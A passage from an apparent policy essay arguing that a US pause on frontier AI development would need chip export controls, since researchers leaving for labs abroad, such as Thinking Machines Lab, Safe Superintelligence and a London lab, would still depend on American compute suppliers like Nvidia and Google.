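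Thinking Machines Lab will get at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes 'significant investment' in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the commitment at tens of billions of dollars. Even a gigawatt of the older GB200s would equal roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million H100s, about what a laboratory needs to match today's best models. So a company barely a year old was promised a frontier laboratory's compute, largely because of its people.

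The start-ups also show how much talented people want chips. Sutskever says his company studies "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", which sounds like a bet on ideas over scale. But The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that the company has since made a deal for Vera Rubin chips that should increase its compute tenfold. If good ideas easily replaced compute, this company would have less reason than most to buy so much more.

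### What exiles would lack

Both start-ups had American suppliers that were willing and allowed to serve them. The suppliers were also investors: Nvidia put money into both companies, and Google's parent, Alphabet, into one. Moving abroad does not remove the dependence on American suppliers. Ineffable Intelligence, a London laboratory that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, chose Google to provide its computers, according to PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026). If an American pause law barred American companies from selling compute for frontier training anywhere, Google would have to turn such a customer away.

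Researchers who moved abroad could look for a foreign cloud provider, but it would probably also run on American chips. Redwood Research judges that what individuals remember is "probably insufficient" to compete with American companies. A pause would make those companies easier to compete with, but the researchers would still need someone to supply computing power.

The reply fails if Washington halts the work at home but leaves chip export rules unchanged, because talent would then attract chips abroad as quickly as it has in America. Under the rules of December 2026, Nvidia could sell a gigawatt of chips to a team in Paris without a licence, and falling sales to American laboratories would give it a strong reason to do so. Investors might also pay a great deal for a share in one of the few teams still free to continue the work.

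Most departing researchers would have more trouble raising money than Sutskever and Murati, who were among the best-known people in the field and raised theirs while frontier development was legal everywhere. An investor in a laboratory founded abroad during a pause would have to consider American sanctions and the chance that the pause would end before the laboratory had anything to sell.

Even with a willing supplier, chips take time to arrive. Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab aim to deploy the first Vera Rubin systems in early 2027, about two years after Thinking Machines launched. A relocated laboratory on the same schedule would get its chips as a two-year pause was ending. Safe Superintelligence got access to chips in less than half that time by renting from Google, but American hyperscalers are the suppliers that an American pause could most easily stop.
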